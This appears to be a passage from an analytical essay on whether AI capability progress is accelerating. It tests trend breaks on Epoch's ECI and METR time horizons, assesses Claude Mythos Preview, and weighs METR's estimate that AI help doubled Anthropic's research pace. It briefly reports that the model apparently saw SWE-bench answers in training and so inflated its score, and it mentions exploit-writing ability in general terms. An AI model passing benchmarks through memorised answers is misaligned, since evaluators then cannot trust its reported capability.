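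An uneven scale, the problem Lewis raised, could also make a straight trend line bend. But the ECI and the time horizon are built differently and bend at about the same time, so a fault in either scale is a less likely explanation.

### Whether the speed-up is limited to checkable tasks

The fourth metric, WeirdML, showed no speed-up, and a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch AI suggests that the format may be the reason, since a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. This fits a wider suspicion that progress sped up mainly on the tasks developers trained models for, which are the tasks a computer can mark.

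WeirdML is weak evidence for this, because its answers are checkable too. It tests coding under unusual restrictions, so its results suggest the gains may not transfer well even within programming. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before the reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect.

METR's November 2026 tests are more relevant because they include work that calls for judgment, on which models did worse than on coding. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the limits of AI, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised, according to Newsroom America. But the dispute is about how fast models are improving, which a low score doesn't measure. Models could be weak at judgment and still be improving at it twice as fast as in 2023. To find out, METR would have to give the same tasks to models from 2023 and 2024, which gets harder as developers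 withdraw those models. For now, the speed-up is well established only for mathematics and programming.

### Whether the boost is temporary

The speed-up may also be real but temporary, because developers can't keep multiplying reinforcement learning as cheaply as they did at first. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary from early 2026, makes this case. It estimated that horizons were doubling every 3.5 months and expected the doubling time to return to about seven months during 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets.

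A temporary boost looks like a change of slope while it lasts and like a jump afterwards. If horizons doubled every 3.5 months for two years instead of every seven, they would double nearly seven times rather than about three and a half, and end up about ten times longer than they would have been. If the old rate then returned, the chart would show two parallel lines with a steep stretch between them. Fitting that shape requires a second break date, which can't be estimated until the slowdown appears in the data.

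Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models and found that the steepest point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. They propose that a model's ability is the product of separate technologies, each of which grows fast and then levels off. The product looks exponential as long as new technologies keep arriving. They present this as a plausible alternative to METR's trend, not as a forecast.

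The simple S-curve has already failed. Such a curve is steepest at half its ceiling. This one was steepest in June 2025, when the best horizon was around 100 minutes, so its ceiling was a little over three hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in their data, had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours the following February. METR's revised tasks account for part of the rise, but 12 hours is still more than double the ceiling after adjusting for them.

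The method made such a failure likely. Ge and colleagues fitted the curve by minimising errors measured in minutes, so a 10% error on a 160-minute horizon counted far more than a 1,000% error on GPT-3's nine-second horizon. The last few models therefore determined nearly the whole curve.

Their two-part version is harder to dismiss. It has gains from ordinary training growing fastest in November 2024, and gains from reasoning due to grow fastest in June 2026. After that, reasoning could contribute at most one more doubling of the time horizon. At the rate Kinniment and colleagues reported in November, one doubling every 3.6 months, models would have completed that doubling by late September. But METR's rate summarises a longer period and would hardly reflect a slowdown in the last few months of it, so models released in 2027 will be a better test.

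The evidence from 2026 so far is mostly against a slowdown. METR's latest doubling time is almost the same as the 3.5 months at the start of the year, and GPT-6 Astra brought the top ECI score back to its trend line in September. There are also signs of a further speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding that Anthropic has progressed about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before. He adds that someone who looked only at public models could see a single step at Claude Mythos Preview and no other change. A steeper line describes the progress better than a single step when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

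That is an example of the hidden gap between building a model and releasing it. The finding is also evidence against a purely temporary boost, at least at one company, though it rests partly on data that outsiders can't see. The slowdown forecast covers another year.

### How many models it takes

One model can suggest a jump but can't show what follows it. On the ECI, recent record-holders are typically about 1.2 points off the trend line, and the line itself is uncertain, so chance is an unlikely explanation only when a new model is at least 4 or 5 points above it. The time horizon is much noisier. Cotra gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which spans more than a year of progress at four months per doubling. A second measure helps because it can give a different result. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that the same model was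 slightly above the trend at a 50% success rate but on the trend, or slightly below it, at 80%.

Separating a jump from a new slope takes several later models. If *n* record-holders arrive at equal intervals of Δ years and scatter by s points around their line, the standard error of the slope is

s / (Δ·√(n(n² − 1)/12))

With a new record every month and a half and a scatter of 1.2 points, four models give a standard error of 4.3 points a year. Combining this with the uncertainty in the current rate of 14 points a year, about 1.1 points, gives the number of models needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real change:

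| New rate (points a year) | Later record-holders needed after the first | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 28 (doubled) | 3 | 4 to 5 months |
| 8 (back to the old rate) | 6 | 9 months |
| 18 (about 1.3 times as fast) | 10 | 15 months |

These figures are minimums because they assume that the scatter is independent from one model to the next, that the analyst knows when the break happened, and that Epoch AI doesn't change the index in the meantime. By these figures, AI Impacts' threshold of three points is reasonable for a dramatic change but too low for a modest one. The final table applies the same counts to each explanation.

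| Explanation | Observations that would support it | Later record-holders needed |
|---|---|---|
| Longer gap between releases | The gain matches the usual rate once divided by the time since the earlier model | None |
| Changed instrument | Older models' scores move as well when testers rerun them on the new version | None |
| One-off jump | Later models stay above the old line by a constant amount | 3 to rule out a doubled rate, 10 to rule out a rate 1.3 times as fast |
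| Lasting change of slope | Later models move further and further above the old line | 3 if the rate has doubled, 10 if it is 1.3 times as fast |
| Temporary boost from reinforcement learning | The rate falls back to about 8 points a year, but scores stay well above the line from before 2024 | 6 after the slowdown begins |
| Speed-up on checkable tasks only | The line gets steeper in coding and mathematics but not on tasks that need judgment | None if testers can still run the old models, otherwise 3 to 10 |

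## Applying the tests to Claude Mythos Preview and the models after it

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but offered it only to selected partners, for use in securing their own systems, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software security flaws. It is the strongest candidate since o1 for a break in the trend because, by Anthropic's own measurements, it is well above the trend line through the company's earlier models.

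### The gain on Anthropic's own index

In the system card for Mythos Preview, the technical document that accompanies a new model, Anthropic introduced its own version of the ECI, the AECI. It applies Epoch AI's statistical method to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal ones. Few tests link the internal scores to the public ones, so absolute scores on the two indices can't be compared. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored 155.2 on the public ECI and about 152.5 on the AECI.

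In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, published nine days after the Mythos Preview announcement, Anthropic fitted a straight line to the scores of eight of its models up to Opus 4.6. It used each model's best-scoring setting and included only models that beat every earlier Anthropic model. The line rises 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it, or about five months of progress at that rate, while Opus 4.7 scored only 1.0 point above it.

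A long gap between releases can't explain this, since Mythos Preview came only two months after Opus 4.6. The measurement is less certain, because most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview and so few helped determine its score. Anthropic described the error bars as quite large.

### How the breakpoint changes the slope ratio

To test for acceleration, Anthropic divided the rate of progress after a chosen breakpoint by the rate before it. It tried a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. These two gave the lowest and highest ratios:

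| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The rate of 67.4 points a year is based on two months and one new model, so an error of 2 points in Mythos Preview's score would change it by about 12 points a year.

A jump with no acceleration would produce similar ratios. Suppose every model up to Opus 4.6 lay on a line rising 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview landed 5.8 points above it. A line through Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview would rise 29 points a year, 2.1 times the underlying rate, and a line through the last two would rise 48 points a year, 3.6 times the underlying rate. The slope ratio therefore can't distinguish a jump from a change of slope when the suspected jump is the last point on the chart.

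Even the earlier rate is uncertain. One system card puts it at 15.7 points a year and the other at 13.6, though both should cover nearly the same models. Opus 4.7 added no data point to Anthropic's calculation because it scored below Mythos Preview. Anthropic acknowledged that it did not know whether later models would continue the steeper trend.

### The same model on public tests

The jump looks smaller against other companies' models. *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis from May 2026, used published benchmark results and Epoch AI's code to estimate Mythos Preview's score on the public ECI. The first estimate was 160.4, about one month ahead of the industry's trend. Replacing one flawed benchmark and adding several others raised it to 161.5, or two months ahead. The ranges for these leads run from one month behind the trend to 4.5 months ahead. A lead of one or two months is only 1 or 2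 points, which is about how far record-holding models usually fall from the trend line.

The choice of baseline explains part of the difference between two months and five. Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with its own models, while the analysis compared it with all developers' models. The estimated gain on the public index from Opus 4.6's score of 155.2 was 5 to 6 points in two months, when the usual rate would have added a little over 2. Mythos Preview was therefore a big step for Anthropic, though ordinary by the industry's standards. But the excess of 3 to 4 points is still smaller than the 5.8 on the AECI.

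Mythos Preview's lead over the trend varied a lot between benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified it scored 93.9%, which was ten months ahead. OpenAI had found that at least 82 of that benchmark's 500 problems were invalid, and solving only the valid ones would give a score of at most 83.6%. Mythos Preview must therefore have passed more than half of the invalid ones, which suggests that it had seen some of the answers in training. Anthropic denies that memorisation was the main reason for the model's gains. The model was about three months ahead on SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of coding problems, and about one month ahead on a set of very hard academic questions. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, it scored 82.0%, just behind the 82.7% of GPT-5.5, which came out later in April.

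People expected the largest jump in cybersecurity. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software from a short description, Mythos Preview scored 83%, up from 67% for Opus 4.6. That was almost exactly on the industry's trend, and GPT-5.5 scored 82%. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network, finishing all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. Opus 4.6 had already reached 28 steps in its best attempt, and GPT-5.5 finished in two of ten. The pooled results of all the cyber tests put Mythos Preview 0.75 months ahead of the trend, and only 2.6 months ahead at the optimistic end of the range.

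That pooled figure may not show a narrower jump. Epoch AI separates finding a flaw from writing the code that exploits it, and CyberGym mostly tests finding flaws. Anthropic tested exploit writing on an old version of the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so reliably and could use four different bugs. Nobody has a trend line for that test across companies, so a real leap in writing exploits remains possible.

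The time horizon estimate is too imprecise to show whether Mythos Preview was on trend or five months ahead of it. METR put the model's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. If the frontier had doubled every four months from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, it would have reached about 17 hours by April. A model five months ahead of that trend would have reached about 40 hours, which is also inside the interval.

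### What caused the jump

The simplest explanation for the gain is a larger model. According to leaked information, Mythos Preview belongs to a new tier of models larger than Opus. That would explain why Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was back near the old trend line. It would also make the gain a one-off, unless Anthropic adds another tier. Anthropic has not published the model's training compute. One outside guess is 10²⁷ FLOP, which would roughly match the industry's long-run growth in training compute, so the model could be much larger than Opus and still fit that trend.

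Anthropic credits human research for the gains. It interviewed the people responsible for the gains it could identify, and they said that the AI models of the time had given little help. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to support in public because the details would help competitors. Outsiders often guess that better pretraining was the cause. The model could also be larger, since developers often introduce new methods and a new size together.

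The choice of benchmarks probably enlarged the jump. Anthropic called this choice its greatest uncertainty, because another reasonable selection could have given more or less weight to Mythos Preview's strengths. On the public index, the model's excess gain over Opus 4.6 was half to two-thirds as large as the lead on the AECI. Public scores have their own problems, but this is a fair indication of how much of the jump remains when the tests change.

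AI help with research is the weakest explanation for this jump. Any help came from earlier models, because Mythos Preview did not exist while Anthropic was developing the methods behind it. Anthropic also investigated several early claims that the new model had made a major research contribution on its own. It found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had first thought, and that some were careful execution of a human's idea.

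A larger model and better human-made methods therefore best explain the gain, though the choice of tests made it look bigger. The AI explanation is more relevant to the models that came afterwards.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

In an informal, opt-in poll, Anthropic asked its technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them than having no AI at all. The average answer was about four times, but Anthropic did not consider such quick answers reliable. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines what the figure means. Read literally, it means that Anthropic would value the model as much as having its staff do four hours of work in every hour. If that were true, Redwood Research would expect powerful AI much sooner.

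Anthropic argued that four times the productivity still gave less than twice the progress, and that doubling progress would take roughly ten times as much uplift again. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the same relationship with different assumptions. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods. If each contributes half, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour. If computing power for experiments and labour matter equally, tripling the rate takes nine times the labour. In symbols, the overall speed-up is

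s × uᵉ + (1 − s)

where u is the uplift to labour, s is the share of progress that comes from better methods, and e measures how much labour matters in finding them. Cotra's simple case sets both s and e to one half. Anthropic's claim, that doubling progress would take an uplift of about 40, fits an e of about 0.3. The choice of e makes a large difference:

| Uplift to researchers' labour | Overall speed-up if e = 0.5 | Overall speed-up if e = 0.3 |
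|---|---|---|
| 4 (Anthropic's poll on Mythos Preview) | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 12 (informal reports from staff, autumn 2026) | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 40 | 3.7 | 2.0 |

Nobody has measured e well. Cotra also thinks faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining a doubled rate now takes an uplift of around 10 rather than 9.

An uplift in coding produces a smaller overall uplift because coding is only part of a researcher's job. In July, METR (2026) considered an eightfold rise in the amount of code Anthropic produced. If researchers had spent half their time coding before AI, METR's simplest model gives an overall uplift of √8, or about 2.8. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

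With either value of e, Mythos Preview could have sped up the development of its successors by roughly a third to a half. Anthropic had relied on the fact that the model could not replace its senior researchers, but that is a weak argument against a speed-up of this size. In a May review of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

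### METR's assessment of November 2026

On 5 November, METR published its assessment of progress inside Anthropic, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, hiring and the use of AI. METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as in the baseline period of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

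The main published evidence is the AECI, which now includes scores for several unreleased models. METR estimates that it has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. This wider range better reflects the uncertainty, because the 95% interval depends on METR having picked the right analysis.

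A second measure gives a similar figure. Anthropic's public risk report for August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated from the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold speed-up.

METR has published part of its reasoning for attributing about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It is confident that training compute was not growing faster than before, which rules out the most obvious alternative explanation. It thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and that AI became the main cause later. It also found that AI working on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". So if METR is right, AI has contributed to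 the acceleration mostly by making people faster.

The rest of the reasoning is missing because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including estimates of progress in methods and details of possible bottlenecks. METR admits that readers have to rely on its judgment more than is ideal. It took no payment from Anthropic but noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety.

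The 80% is therefore an informed opinion that outsiders can't check. Some of the public material counts against it. Two of the 11 researchers METR quoted mentioned hiring, one as the biggest factor. Another preferred an explanation unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted.

The attribution matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. In its stock-market filing, Anthropic wrote only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

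### Other readings of the same chart

METR's chart is hard to explain as a single jump at Mythos Preview, because the unreleased models kept moving further from the old trend line. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's estimate of the acceleration rose from about 1.7 to 1.9, matching METR's, as Anthropic added newer models.

A jump followed by a smaller rise in slope fits well, though. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the chart with a jump at Mythos Preview and found that progress afterwards was 1.63 times as fast as before. The figure rose to 1.69 when dprkay assumed that the new model took ten weeks to have any effect on research. If the earlier rate was about 15 points a year, 1.63 times is about 25 and METR's 1.9 times is about 29. After six months, the two lines are only 2 points further apart, which is too little to distinguish them because every score is uncertain by more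 than that.

The dates slightly favour the jump. METR starts the faster period in October 2025, but Anthropic's own scores followed a straight line until February 2026, through Opus 4.6. A jump can make a fitted break appear earlier than the jump itself, as probably happened with Epoch AI's break in April 2024. This evidence is weak because Anthropic has since recalculated its scores.

dprkay suspects that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently. Opus models have lately gained almost 35 points a year, faster than the Mythos line itself. They can't do so for long without overtaking the larger models. Anthropic may be training them on Mythos's output, which would be catching up rather than a faster frontier.

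nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers a more deflationary explanation in a recent post there. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 with the arrival of reasoning models, and Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's doubled in late 2025, and the change is visible on the public ECI without any internal data. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have made large-scale reinforcement learning work later than OpenAI did. Nobody credited AI assistants with the 2024 speed-up, because they weren't yet good enough.

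This is the most serious challenge to METR's view of the cause. It explains the delay between the two companies and needs no new mechanism. But Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, well before its rate changed, and METR saw evidence on the cause that nostalgebraist did not. A late switch to reinforcement learning would give one new, steady rate, while AI help should keep making the line steeper as the models improve. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year.

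### Whether other companies have sped up

The public frontier rose at just under 15 ECI points a year both before and after GPT-5, so it shows no second break. If AI help had doubled the rate of progress across the industry since late 2025, the top score should have been several points higher.

OpenAI's models may have improved somewhat faster after GPT-5. They gained 7.3 points in the 7.6 months from o1 to GPT-5, or 11.5 a year, and 16 points in the 13 months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, or nearly 15 a year. The second rate is about 1.3 times the first, but the comparison depends on three models, so the difference could easily be noise.

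When METR included every developer's models in its AECI analysis, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. If the earlier scores were too low, they would exaggerate Anthropic's later gains and make the doubling partly an artefact. If its models are less tuned to benchmarks, pooling the companies would hide some of its real progress.

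An industry's growth can appear to accelerate when no single company's growth has. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, and the combined rate rose because Anthropic was becoming a larger part of the total. The ECI frontier could steepen in the same way if Anthropic stays in the lead and keeps its faster rate.

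### The verdict on Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview was probably a real jump for Anthropic. Its 5.8 points on the AECI are more than ordinary scatter, but public tests suggest a smaller gain, and five months is just short of six, a useful threshold for a discontinuity. It was not a discontinuity for the industry, because a lead of one or two months is within the margin of error and GPT-5.5 matched the model on most comparable tests within weeks.

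The case for a lasting acceleration at Anthropic is stronger now than it was in April, because several later models have stayed above the old trend line and moved further from it. A rate between 1.4 and 2 times the old one fits the evidence best. AI help probably caused part of the acceleration, but we can't separate its effect from a late gain from reinforcement learning using public evidence.

The next few public models should help show whether Anthropic is improving at 25 to 29 points a year. Its models now lead the ECI alongside OpenAI's, so if it is improving that fast and releases its models without long delays, the top public score should rise by 12 to 14 points in six months, compared with 7 on the existing trend. A difference that large would show up within about three more record-setting models. If the top score stays on the existing trend through mid-2027, either Anthropic's faster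 progress didn't last, or much of it was on tests that only Anthropic runs.
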